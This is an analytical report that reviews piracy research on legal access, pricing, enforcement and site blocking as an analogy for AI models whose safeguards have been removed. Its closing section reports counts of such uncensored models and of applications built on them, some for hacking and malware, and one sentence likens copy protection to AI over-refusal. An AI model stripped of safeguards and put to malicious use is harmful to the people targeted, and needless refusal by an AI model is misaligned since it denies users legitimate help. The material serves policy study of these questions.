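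That conclusion suits film companies, which have long asked for stronger enforcement. Part of the trial's funding came from a Carnegie Mellon University programme that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body. The researchers state that nobody outside their team had oversight or editorial control. The Hulu study was part of the same programme, and a studio supplied the data on older films. The NBC study had support from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the Sloan Foundation.

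The funding is a reason to check the interpretation more carefully than the trial's main result, which rests on random assignment and a simple comparison. The trial did not make piracy riskier for any household, so it did not test whether that would have worked better. Michael Smith is an author of all four studies, so their broad agreement on the effect of legal access is not independent replication.

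## How much do price and scattered catalogues matter?

When ABC joined Hulu, viewers gained a source that was legal, convenient and free, so we can't tell from the drop in piracy which of these mattered most. *Price, Piracy, and Search* (Rajavi, Danaher and Newby, 2024) recounts a dispute over the same question in the early years of iTunes. Steve Jobs warned record companies that charging more than 99 cents a song would encourage piracy. The chairman of EMI Music replied that convenience and better value deterred piracy, but that he wasn't persuaded a lower price did.

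### Choosing a film in the laboratory

Ćwiakowski, Giergiczny and Krawczyk (2016), in *Pirates in the Lab*, separated price from convenience by setting both themselves. Polish students each picked one of seven well-known films. They then saw 12 pairs of copies of it, one legal and one unauthorised, and ranked the two copies and a third option, watching nothing. The copies differed as follows:

| Feature | Legal copy | Unauthorised copy |
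|---|---|---|
| Price | 0, 5, 10 or 15 złoty | 0, 5, 10 or 15 złoty |
| Wait before the film starts | None or 15 minutes | None or 15 minutes |
| Picture quality | Always high | High or low |
| Risk of a fine | None | None, or a 30% chance of losing 25 złoty |

Fifteen złoty was about €3.50. The researchers then carried out one of each student's choices. The student paid the price, watched that copy and took any risk that came with it, so students had reason to state their preferences truthfully. The money went to the copyright holders if the copy was legal and to the owners of a pirate site if it was unauthorised.

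Ćwiakowski and colleagues used the rankings to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a copy's appeal. Dividing this effect by the effect of a one-złoty price cut gives the feature's value in złoty. For example, if making a copy legal raised its appeal to a student as much as taking 3 złoty off the price, legality was worth 3 złoty to that student.

Their account for LSE Business Review gives a figure only for the value students placed on legality. Students would pay more for a legal copy than for an otherwise identical unauthorised one, but for most the difference was less than €1. They also placed a significant value on seeing the film immediately. The threat of a fine worked alongside their preference for legality without weakening it, although some researchers had feared it would. Students were willing to pay more for a legal copy in sessions where the money went to the Polish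 Film Institute, a public body that supports ambitious films.

The 30% chance of a fine cost students 7.5 złoty on average, or about €1.80. If they valued the risk at that amount, it would have deterred most of them more than illegality did. However, few people who pirate at home face nearly so high a chance of a fine. The students also knew that researchers would see their choices, which may have made them favour legal copies. None of them had to learn how to pirate, whereas Danaher and colleagues thought that learning how was the main obstacle for NBC's former customers.

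### Who responds to a lower price

In January 2019, Ireland cut its sales tax on e-books, which allowed a test outside the laboratory. To check that readers paid less, Rajavi and colleagues compared archived front pages of Kobo, a large e-book shop. By mid-February, the same titles cost 14% less on average, although only 38 were still on those pages to compare.

They then obtained weekly counts of visits to e-book piracy sites from MUSO, a London company that tracks piracy. The other European countries had not followed the same trend as Ireland before the tax cut, so a simple difference-in-differences comparison would have been unreliable. Instead, they combined 18 countries that had not cut the tax, weighting them so that the combination matched Ireland's piracy during 2018. The gap that opened in 2019 is their estimate of the effect of lower prices. Converted into percentages, the results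 are:

| Visits to e-book piracy sites | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | −5% | −25% to +20% |
| Direct, by typing in the address | 0% | −25% to +34% |
| Indirect, from a search or a link | −27% | −47% to 0% |

Rajavi and colleagues conclude that experienced pirates, who go straight to a site they know, neither notice nor care what a legal copy costs. People who search for a pirated book are less experienced and may see the legal price while searching. The fall in their visits grew to between 35% and 45% in the last months of the study, which is consistent with searchers discovering the new prices gradually.

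The contrast between the two groups is less certain than it looks. The interval for direct visits is wide enough to include a substantial fall, and the result for indirect visits is only just statistically significant. Some Irish pirates may also have switched from searching to typing in addresses for reasons unrelated to price. The 27% fall in indirect visits amounts to roughly 100,000 visits a week. If all of those had become direct visits, direct visits would have risen by about 17%, and the estimate can't rule out a rise of that size.

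Evidence from Belgium and Portugal supports the price explanation. Both countries cut the tax too, but retailers there kept their prices the same, and piracy showed no clear change. In 2019, e-book revenue grew 5.5% in Ireland, against 2.6% in the comparison countries. The number of Irish customers grew more slowly than elsewhere, so the extra money apparently came from people who already bought e-books. Rajavi and colleagues suggest that the cost of an e-reader, generally more than $100, kept other pirates from switching. Switching to a legal service can also involve a fixed cost, which a small discount on each book does little to offset.

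Whether people think a price is fair may matter as well as how high it is. *Digital Piracy and the Perception of Price Fairness*, by Kukla-Gryz, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz, studied customers of a large Polish e-book shop. According to a summary by CultureCase (2025), piracy was associated with a feeling that prices were unfair, not necessarily with the prices themselves, and the feeling was about the whole creative industry more than particular authors. People who pirate may also call prices unfair to excuse themselves, so convincing them that prices are fair might not change their behaviour.

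### Making legal copies easier to use

Copy protection makes a legal file worse without changing its price, by limiting what the buyer can do with it. Rajavi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang, which found that paid downloads on iTunes rose after the store removed copy protection from its music. Sales are an indirect measure of piracy, since the extra sales could have come from existing customers buying more. Still, copy protection resembles over-refusal in AI, because both are meant to stop misuse but also burden people who are doing nothing wrong.

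Getting people to try a legal service may not be enough to change their habits. *Incentivising 'pirates' to pay* describes an experiment that surveyed comic-book readers three times and gave a random group free digital comics from a legal seller after each survey. The first gift encouraged readers to open an account, install the app and explore the catalogue, and the second was meant to hook them on a series. The researchers found no consistent change in what people read or what they would pay for digital comics. They suggest that readers valued digital copies less than paper ones, so whether they bought any may have depended on the price.

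### Income and awareness in Europe

Across the European Union, piracy tends to be lower in countries with higher average incomes and in those where more people know about legal offers. It tends to be higher in countries with more income inequality and a larger share of young people. These results come from *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024), an analysis of MUSO's data for 2017 to 2023 by EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office.

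Youth unemployment had no consistent relationship with piracy. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* reports that higher youth unemployment was associated with more piracy of films and live sport but less piracy of television and music. The office suggests that piracy of television and music may be lower because unemployed young people live with parents who pay for subscriptions. But many of those subscriptions include films, so it is unclear why film piracy would be higher.

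Income also leaves much of the difference in piracy between countries unexplained. Romania, one of the EU's poorer members, was among the three countries with the fewest visits to pirate sites, at seven to eight a month per internet user. Estonia, which is richer, had more than 20.

EUIPO (2024) went further in its press release, saying that greater awareness of legal offers "helps reduce piracy". A comparison of countries can't establish that, because people who don't want to pirate have more reason to find out what is legally available. EUIPO also runs a tool that directs people to legal offers, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

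The latest edition extends the data to 2024. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026), a presentation for the office, reports an EU average of 9.2 visits a month per internet user that year, down from 10.2 in 2023. Television accounted for half of the 2023 figure, at 5.1 visits, compared with 0.9 for film and 0.6 for music.

### Did rising prices and split catalogues bring piracy back?

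Streaming services have raised their prices, and studios have moved films and series to services of their own, so watching everything legally takes several subscriptions. Viewers often complain that this has recreated the problem streaming once solved. In 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, named living costs and split catalogues as reasons people pirate. It still expected pirate services to lose users, according to TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy* (2025). TorrentFreak traced the forecast's citations to data from 2017 to 2020, before much of the splitting took place in Europe. Europol replied that the forecast was based on its current analysis.

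In Godinho de Matos and colleagues' cost model, a higher subscription fee gives people a reason to cancel, but those who stay pay no more than before to watch another film. A split catalogue gives even those who stay a reason to pirate. Suppose a film moves to a rival service, and a viewer values it $2 more than their second choice. If avoiding the effort and guilt of pirating is worth only $1.50 to them, they will pirate the film, even though the subscription price hasn't changed. For heavy pirates, a price rise may hardly matter, because the households in that trial valued a Netflix-sized catalogue at only about $3.25 a month, well below what Netflix already charged.

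The closest thing to a test of splitting a catalogue is NBC's departure from iTunes, which increased piracy of its programmes. But those programmes went from being sold as single episodes on iTunes to being sold on DVD, whereas a split today usually moves programmes from one subscription service to another. In the Irish study, Rajavi and colleagues warn that their result on prices may not apply to subscriptions, where one price covers a whole catalogue. They also studied a price cut, and a rise could have a larger effect if it pushed paying customers to learn to pirate.

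The yearly totals don't show a comeback. These are the worldwide counts in MUSO's *2024 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2025) and MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026), in billions of visits to piracy sites:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 103.9 | 96.8 | 83.4 | −20% |
| Film | 29.6 | 24.3 | 16.8 | −43% |
| Music | 17.2 | 14.0 | 8.4 | −51% |
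| Publishing | 63.6 | 66.4 | 65.8 | +3% |
| Software | 15.2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | −26% |
| All | 229.4 | 216.3 | 185.6 | −19% |

The popular claim fits the preceding years better. Visits to piracy sites from the EU rose by 3.3% in 2022, mainly because of television, and music piracy worldwide rose between 2021 and 2023, though not to its earlier level.

MUSO nevertheless blames split catalogues for the persistence of television piracy. Its report on 2024 presents a 6.8% fall in visits to television piracy sites under the heading "Fragmentation Continues to Fuel Growth". Television piracy might have fallen further if one service had carried everything, as music services nearly do. But films are scattered across the same services as series, and film piracy fell more than twice as fast. MUSO attributes that partly to earlier digital releases and to the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which left fewer big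 films to pirate.

Visits for pirated live sport fell from about 9.9 billion in 2024 to 9.7 billion in 2025. Sport's share of television piracy visits rose from 10.3% to 11.6% because other visits fell faster. The company also describes live sport as the fastest-growing part of television piracy, and attributes this to expensive rights and scattered coverage.

Publishing is the exception to the decline, and nearly three-quarters of visits for pirated publications are for manga, or Japanese comics. MUSO attributes this to fans translating new chapters faster than publishers do, which would make the problem more about service than price. That can't be the whole explanation, because Japan had the third-highest number of these visits, and readers there need no translation.

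### What the counts miss

MUSO counts a new visit whenever someone opens a piracy site after at least 30 minutes away. One visit might be for a single episode or for thousands of songs, so visits can fall while the amount pirated stays the same. MUSO sells anti-piracy services and data, which gives it a reason to make piracy look like a large problem. It reported a decline despite that incentive, so the trend is more believable than MUSO's explanations for it. The EU figures use the same data, so they don't independently confirm the decline.

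The largest gap in MUSO's counts is paid illegal television. Illegal services charge a monthly fee for channels and films streamed over the internet, often taken from several legal providers. A household that switches from free pirate sites to one of these services disappears from MUSO's counts, even if it pirates more than before. Some of the fall in television visits could therefore come from households making this switch.

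The EU's office tries to fill the gap by counting visits to the pages where people sign up for such services. Visits rose by 10% in 2023, when an average of 2.14% of EU internet users visited one of the pages each month. The office doesn't know how many of these visitors subscribed, so it models scenarios in which 5%, 10% or 15% did. According to TorrentFreak, an earlier estimate commissioned by an anti-piracy industry group found that 4.5% of the EU population used illegal subscriptions in 2021.

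People who pay for these services could often watch the same programmes free on a pirate site. They pay to get a large catalogue in one place, for less than the legal subscriptions would cost together. For them, at least, Newell was half right, because they will pay for a better service but not at the price the legal companies charge.

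## What did enforcement against piracy achieve, and did it do more than legal access?

Enforcement often increased legal sales. Laws that threatened downloaders raised music sales by 22% to 36% in France and Sweden, at least for a time, and closing one huge file-hosting site raised digital film revenue by 6% to 10%. Enforcement's effect on piracy itself is less clear, because many people who lost one pirate site found another. No study has compared enforcement with better legal access in the same market, so any comparison has to draw on separate cases.

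### Laws aimed at users

In 2009, France created an agency called HADOPI to warn people whom rights holders had caught sharing copyrighted files. After two warnings, a subscriber could be taken to court for a third offence within a year and lose their internet connection for up to a month. The bill reached the National Assembly in March 2009, the law took effect in October, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010.

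Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, studied the four largest record companies' weekly iTunes sales from July 2008 to May 2011. They compared France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, where sales had followed the same trend until the spring of 2009. For each country c and week t, they estimated

log sales(c, t) = country(c) + β₁ × after(t) + β₂ × after(t) × France(c) + error(c, t),

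where after(t) is 1 from 30 March 2009 and France(c) is 1 only for France. The coefficient β₂ measures how much more sales grew in France than elsewhere. It came out at 0.203, which converts to 22.5% more tracks sold. A version that allowed each country its own trend gave about 25%.

An ordinary significance test could be misleading because only one country had the law. The researchers reran the analysis five times, each time pretending that one of the other countries had passed it. The French estimate stood out from the other five, with a p-value of 0.03.

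French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when Google searches for the law first jumped. That was 18 months before anyone received a warning, and by May 2011 the agency had not sent a third warning or punished anybody. If the law caused the increase, it did so through what people expected to happen to them. Sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, which the French pirated most, by 17% for rock and pop, and by 7% for classical, jazz and other genres with little piracy. One would expect this order if pirates had become customers, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the increases differed between genres.

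The extra revenue was modest. Danaher, Smith and colleagues put it at about €13.8 million a year if independent labels did as well as the large ones, and Apple kept about 30% of that. Running the agency reportedly cost €12 million a year. Only a fifth of French music sales in 2011 were digital. Even if sales at every digital shop rose by the same percentage as at iTunes, total music sales rose by less than 4%, assuming CD sales did not rise too. The record industry's international body, IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and to write a non-technical version of the paper.

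*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) suggests a different explanation. In its survey of French internet users, people who thought detection likely were no less inclined to pirate than those who thought it unlikely. The paper explains this with a model of a rational pirate. Because a first warning carries no penalty, someone who has not had one can pirate until it arrives and then decide whether to stop. The model also predicts that people who fear detection will download less in the meantime to delay the warning, but the survey showed no sign of that.

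The law covered only peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, and people with many pirates among their friends seemed to move to direct downloads and other channels that the agency did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues conclude that publicity about legal services, rather than fear of the law, raised iTunes sales. The agency's own campaigns began more than a year after the increase started, so they can't have started it, but press coverage of the debate might have. The survey also doesn't rule out deterrence, because heavy pirates have the most reason to learn about the risk of detection, which could hide a deterrent effect in this kind of comparison.

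The law changed which films people saw in the cinema. In *What are the effects of the Hadopi law?*, Bellégo and de Nijs (2016) found that American films' share of the French market grew by about 9%, and by more among young audiences. They judged the law effective "at least partially and temporarily". Their longer paper, *The redistributive effect of online piracy on the box office performance*, found no growth in the market as a whole, so American films gained at the expense of other films.

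Sweden's law, which took effect on 1 April 2009, made it easier for rights holders to take file sharers to court. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. Both effects then disappeared almost completely. They suggest this was probably because the authorities barely enforced the law. Internet traffic includes more than file sharing, so if other uses stayed the same, file sharing fell by more than 16%.

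The French effect may also have faded. The gap between France and the other countries seems to narrow towards the end of the data, though Danaher, Smith and colleagues could not distinguish this from chance. Their estimate of 22% to 25% is an average over 26 months, so it would not show a decline. If weak enforcement ended the Swedish effect within six months, it is odd that the French effect lasted 18 months without a single warning. Perhaps the French law stayed in people's minds because parliament first rejected it, then passed it, and then had to amend it after the constitutional court struck down its main part.

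### Closing a site that held the files

In January 2012, American authorities shut down Megaupload, a storage site that was then the 13th most visited on the internet. It held more than 25 petabytes of files, most of them pirated. The closure affected every country on the same day, so there was no unaffected country to compare with.

Danaher and Smith (2013), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, estimated how Megaupload's closure affected digital film sales by comparing countries where many people had used the site with countries where few had. Sales drop every January after the Christmas peak. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues explain that the drop in 2012 was smaller where Megaupload had been more popular, and that the following January showed no such pattern. Extending this relationship to a hypothetical country with no Megaupload users gives an estimate of how sales would have changed without the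 closure.

On that basis, the analysis using two studios' data found that the closure raised digital revenue by 6% to 10%. A later version with three studios narrowed the range to 6.5% to 8.5%, according to Smith's summary. The estimates cover the 18 weeks after the closure, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Pulling the Plug on Digital Piracy*, so the effect may have been temporary.

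Megaupload's closure, however, reduced box office revenue on average, according to *Piracy and box office movie revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017). The study compared films that had been available on the site with films that had not, and found that only those that opened in many cinemas earned more after the closure. One likely reason is that people who pirate a small film tell others about it, which helps small films more than films with large advertising budgets.

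Some of the effect may have come from changes at other hosts. Within days of Megaupload's closure, two competitors stopped letting users download files uploaded by others, and many other hosts followed. New hosts then entered the market faster than before.

### Closing a site that held only links

German police had closed Kino.to, a different kind of site, in June 2011. It linked to some 21,000 films and 106,000 television episodes, but almost all the files were on servers that belonged to others and stayed online after the raid. Before it closed, Kino.to had received 79% of visits to the 20 main sites for pirated streams in Germany.

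*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared all the web browsing of 5,000 Germans in 2011 with that of 5,000 people each in France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used kino.to. Relative to people in those countries, kino.to's former users cut their visits to piracy sites by 27% after it was shut down. If they had all stopped using kino.to without turning to other piracy sites, the fall would have been closer to 79%. Only 17% of the Germans had ever used kino.to, so piracy in the German sample as a whole fell by just 4.5%. Most of the decline came in the first five weeks, after which visits recovered. The working-paper version, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (2015), called the decline short-lived.

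They found no general increase in visits to cinema websites, paid video services or Amazon's DVD pages. But people who had used kino.to and no other pirate site visited cinema websites 2.6% more often. People who already knew other pirate sites used those sites more instead.

News of the raid also seems to have promoted piracy. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, the 100 who read an article about the closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase was concentrated among people who read articles that named alternative sites or reported that viewers faced no legal risk.

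Most of the Germans who had never used kino.to had not visited any other piracy site either, so the 35% rise needs explaining. Aguiar and colleagues added one to each person's weekly visits before taking logarithms, so that weeks with no visits would count. On this scale, someone who had never pirated would show a 35% rise by starting to make one visit in a little under half of all weeks. The readers also chose which articles to read, so some may have opened one about alternatives because they already wanted an alternative.

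The closure also left the market harder to police. At first, the second-largest site took more than half of the visits. A new site appeared after four weeks. A month later, these two sites each had about a third of the market and the other 17 combined had the rest, so closing any one site would have removed about a third of the market at most.

### Blocking one site, then 19, then 53

British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites, but the sites and their files stayed online. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, in May 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them.

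After the 2012 block, people who had used The Pirate Bay heavily visited other BitTorrent sites more and made more use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around a block by making a user appear to be in another country. Their visits to paid streaming services may have risen for a month but did not stay higher. The 2013 blocks raised visits to paid services by about 8% among people who had used the blocked sites. The 2014 blocks raised them by 7% or 12%, depending on whether the analysis included everyone or only people tracked for all seven months. Use of the pirate sites that remained open fell in 2014 too, although it had already been declining faster among heavy users before the blocks.

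In absolute terms, the 2014 increase was small. It amounts to one extra visit to a paid service per affected person every four to six months. The study's raw averages also raise doubts about who was responsible for it:

| Monthly visits to the 53 sites before the block | People | Monthly visits to paid services before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19,525 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1–5 | 3,323 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
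| 5–10 | 798 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10–50 | 852 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| More than 50 | 122 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

People who had hardly used the blocked sites made 0.7 more visits a month to paid services, which were growing anyway. The two groups that had made between 5 and 50 visits a month to the blocked sites increased their use of paid services by less than that. Only the 122 heaviest users increased it by much more. These averages are affected by people joining and leaving the panel. The published estimate instead compares each person with their own past behaviour, but it still appears to depend heavily on that very small group.

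The 2013 estimate is also fragile. The company that collected the data released only averages for ten groups of users, for privacy reasons, and the rise in legal use has a p-value of 0.08 under the study's most cautious significance test. Each study period ended three months after the block, and people may have found new pirate sites after that.

### Why the number of routes might matter

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues argue that enforcement changes behaviour when it makes piracy difficult to resume. Closing a host removes the files, so every link to them stops working. Closing or blocking one index of links leaves the files online, and most users already know another way to reach them. When many indexes disappear together, users have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk a virus.

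They also used the 2013 data to test whether the larger waves of blocking had simply frightened people. Fear of the law should have reduced all kinds of piracy, but visits to unblocked file hosts fell while visits to unblocked BitTorrent sites did not. Many of the blocked sites were indexes of links to those file hosts, so the pattern fits pirated files becoming harder to find better than it fits fear. The German data are consistent with this in one respect, since the people who switched most readily after kino.to closed already knew other pirate sites.

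The British study's review of earlier work also describes two measures that made pirated copies harder to find without closing any site. E-book sales rose by 15% after a private company had pirated copies taken down and removed from search results. In a randomised experiment, moving pirate links for certain films lower in the search results increased legal viewing of those films.

Aguiar and colleagues accept that closing several sites at once might have done more, though they doubt that authorities could keep it up. They put more weight on the limited legal alternatives available to Germans. In 2011, Europeans could not subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix, which reached Germany only in 2014. Even in late 2014, Apple's German store had 11,600 films, compared with about 20,000 on kino.to three years earlier.

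The same explanation could account for the British results. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the first block, and far more people were using paid services by the time of the second and third. The later blocks therefore differed from the first in both the number of sites blocked and the quality of the legal alternative, and three events in one country are too few to separate the effects of the two.

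Digital film revenue rose after Megaupload closed. This is harder to explain by legal supply, because the site closed only seven months after kino.to. But Aguiar and colleagues could easily have missed an 8% increase in digital sales and rentals after kino.to closed. Such sales and rentals made up less than 4% of the German home video market in 2011, and their data included visits to Apple's website but not purchases inside iTunes.

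### Later evidence from Brazil and India

In November 2015, Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, a streaming site with about 60 million visits a month, more than any other pirate site in the country. *From Bootleg to Binge*, which tracks 2,557 Brazilian internet users, reports that the site's users then increased their visits to other pirate streaming sites by 20%, their time on those sites by 61%, and their visits to Netflix by 6%. Closing a single site was enough to raise legal use, contrary to what the British results suggested. This supports the view that having a legal alternative matters, since Brazilians in 2015 had Netflix and Germans in 2011 did not.

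Blocking many sites has not always reduced piracy elsewhere either. Researchers at Chapman and Carnegie Mellon universities, where the British study also originated, examined blocks in India and Brazil. Legal viewing rose by 8.1% after India's 2019 blocks, 3.1% after its 2020 blocks and 5.2% after Brazil's 2021 blocks, according to Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024). But in Brazil, where providers blocked 174 sites, visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* quotes the researchers as saying the blocks were "in essence dispersing some piracy".

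TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* reports a less favourable result. Blocking reduced internet traffic, and so presumably piracy, but did not necessarily increase the use of paid video services. The only legal gain was a marginal increase in television viewing.

Most of the evidence that closures and blocks increase legal film viewing comes from the Chapman and Carnegie Mellon group. The British study and the household trial both came from a Carnegie Mellon programme part-funded by Hollywood's trade body. The group also reported two results that were inconvenient for the studios, the failure of the 2012 block and the dispersal in Brazil. Its positive results still need independent confirmation, and research from outside the group is more mixed.

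### Enforcement and legal access side by side

| Change | What researchers measured | Estimated effect | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | | | |
| French warnings law, 2009 | iTunes music sales | +22% to +25% | 26 months; may have faded |
| Swedish law, 2009 | Music sales | +36% | 6 months, then almost nothing |
| Swedish law, 2009 | Internet traffic | −16% | 6 months, then almost nothing |
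| Kino.to closed, 2011 | Visits to piracy sites | −4.5% overall, −27% among its users | 6 months; partial recovery after 5 weeks |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Digital film revenue | +6% to +10% | 18 weeks |
| Britain blocks 1 site, 2012 | Visits to paid streaming | No lasting change | 3 months |
| Britain blocks 19 sites, 2013 | Visits to paid streaming | +8% | 3 months |
| Britain blocks 53 sites, 2014 | Visits to paid streaming | +7% to +12% | 3 months |
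| MegafilmesHD closed, 2015 | Visits to Netflix | +6% | – |
| India blocks sites, 2019 and 2020 | Legal viewing | +8.1% and +3.1% | – |
| Brazil blocks 174 sites, 2021 | Legal viewing | +5.2% | – |
| **Legal access** | | | |
| NBC leaves iTunes, 2007 | Piracy of its programmes | +11.4% | 2 weeks |
| ABC joins Hulu, 2009 | Piracy of its series | About −18% | 4 weeks |
| Older films added to iTunes, 2011–12 | Piracy of those films | −11.8% | – |
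| Spotify's growth, 2013 | Pirated tracks | 1 fewer per 47 streams | 8 months |
| Free film channels, 2014–15 | Households using BitTorrent | No clear change | 45 days |
| Irish e-book tax cut, 2019 | Visits to e-book piracy sites | −5%, could be zero | 2019 |

We can't tell from the table which approach did more, because most enforcement studies measured legal sales or viewing, while the studies of legal access measured piracy. A percentage change in one doesn't convert into a percentage change in the other. In France, the law added about 90,000 track sales a week to the 401,000 that the large companies would otherwise have made, but that increase is consistent with either a small or a large fall in piracy. Suppose the French were also pirating four million tracks a week. Piracy would have fallen by about 2% if each extra purchase replaced one pirated track, and by more than 22% if each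 replaced ten.

Piracy can also fall without anyone buying more, when people watch less or turn to something free and legal. Legal use and piracy on other sites can rise together, as both Brazilian cases show. IFPI reported a 26% fall in the use of file-sharing networks in France after the law. If Arnold and colleagues are right that users moved to unmonitored channels, total piracy fell by less than 26%.

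The figures also refer to different groups. The 18% for Hulu covers a few series that ABC had just made free, the 27% for kino.to covers all pirate streaming by the site's former users, and the 4.5% covers a whole national sample. Sales figures matter more to a rights holder who wants revenue, and enforcement has the better record on sales. In the case of AI, the aim is for fewer people to use the unauthorised source, and neither list contains a large and lasting success at that.

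### Do the two work better together?

There is a good theoretical reason to think so. For the experienced pirate in the earlier cost example, ten films a month cost $5 by piracy and $20 by subscription. If a block forces this person to spend $20 worth of time finding and learning a new site, piracy still saves them $15 a month, so they recover the $20 in about six weeks. If the subscription were also free, and its catalogue improved enough to reduce the misfit to 60 cents a film, piracy would save only $1 a month. Recovering the $20 would then take 20 months, and most people would not bother.

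The evidence for this is indirect, mainly the contrast between kino.to in 2011 and the later British and Brazilian cases, when better legal services were available. Sweden offers a comparison within a single event, because the legal risk was the same for songs and films. In an earlier version of their study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), Adermon and Liang found that the law raised sales of digital music by 48% and of physical music by 27%, but had no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs. Music may have gained more because listeners had a better legal substitute, although people may also replace a pirated film with television or nothing.

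Arnold and colleagues' model predicts that, in systems like the French one, better legal services increase piracy before the first warning. Pirates who have not yet been warned have less to lose from a warning, because giving up file sharing afterwards would be less of a sacrifice. The survey by Arnold and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it contradicted a related one about the fear of detection. The prediction is therefore more a reason for caution in designing penalties than evidence against combining enforcement with better legal access.

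A direct test of whether enforcement does more than legal access would randomly assign people to get a better legal offer, blocked pirate sites, or both. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2014) reviewed both approaches and concluded that the best combination of business strategy and copyright policy is hard to determine without more evidence. The later studies examined many more blocks, but none varied the legal offer at the same time.

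## Who uses AI models without safeguards, and what for?

The visible uses of unsafeguarded models are mostly general chat and sexual role-play, with less coding and security work. Offenders use them too, but those on the crime forums that researchers have studied seem to rely more on mainstream services. Nobody has counted the users, and a model on a home computer leaves no record for researchers to collect, whereas piracy researchers could track individual households and internet users. The evidence comes from published models, the software built on them, traffic through one commercial service and conversations among offenders.

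### Counting models and copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the most recent count of models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. The company searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies that people had compressed or repackaged, mostly to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts published 52% of the copies. An AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

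Until November 2025, people published about 89 original models without safeguards a month. Then a tool automated the removal of safeguards, and the rate rose to about 338. Because the tool made these models easier to produce, the increase doesn't mean that demand for them nearly quadrupled. About 61% of the publishers released only one model.

Two earlier studies searched the same site. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, looked for words in names, tags and descriptions that suggested missing safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from known examples and traced which models and training data others had been built from. The totals are similar, but they cover different things:

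| Study | Period covered | Repositories | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Any language model matching the search words, one of which was "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to March 2025 | 11,598 | Altered models and models that never had safeguards |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of training data |

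A repository is a page from which people can download a model, and one model can have many repositories. About three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, leaving roughly 3,000 that were not. This is close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found, so the number of distinct models is probably in the low thousands.

### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of models without safeguards, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. One popular ordinary model, small enough to run at home, had 38.4 million downloads. By this measure, unsafeguarded models are a small part of what people download.

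Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Nearly half of these went to ten models. Most of the ten were general-purpose models, including some that developers had released as a starting point for building chatbots and that never had safeguards to remove. Downloading one of those doesn't show that a person wants to avoid refusals.

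The number of users could be far below even an accurate download total, or above it, because Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository and not per person. A developer whose rented server fetches a fresh copy every day adds 365 downloads a year, while a chat website that serves 10,000 people from one copy adds one. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models on other hosting sites, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count.

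### What people build with the models

Software shows more clearly what the models are used for. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used an unsafeguarded model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Only 92 applications, or 6%, were for sexual role-play or stories.

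The company classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It reported no harmless category, so a program that sorts documents presumably counted as ambiguous.

The malicious category is also broader than crime. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, some of which could be lawful. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if it classed all of those as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 in that category must have been something else.

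Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure from an earlier, smaller search. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 GitHub applications and judged most benign. They classed 14, or 6%, as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The difference between 6% and 25% doesn't show that malicious use grew, because the two teams used different search methods and definitions of malice. Neither figure is a share of users. The applications in 10a Labs's count averaged seven stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, so many may have few users besides their developers.

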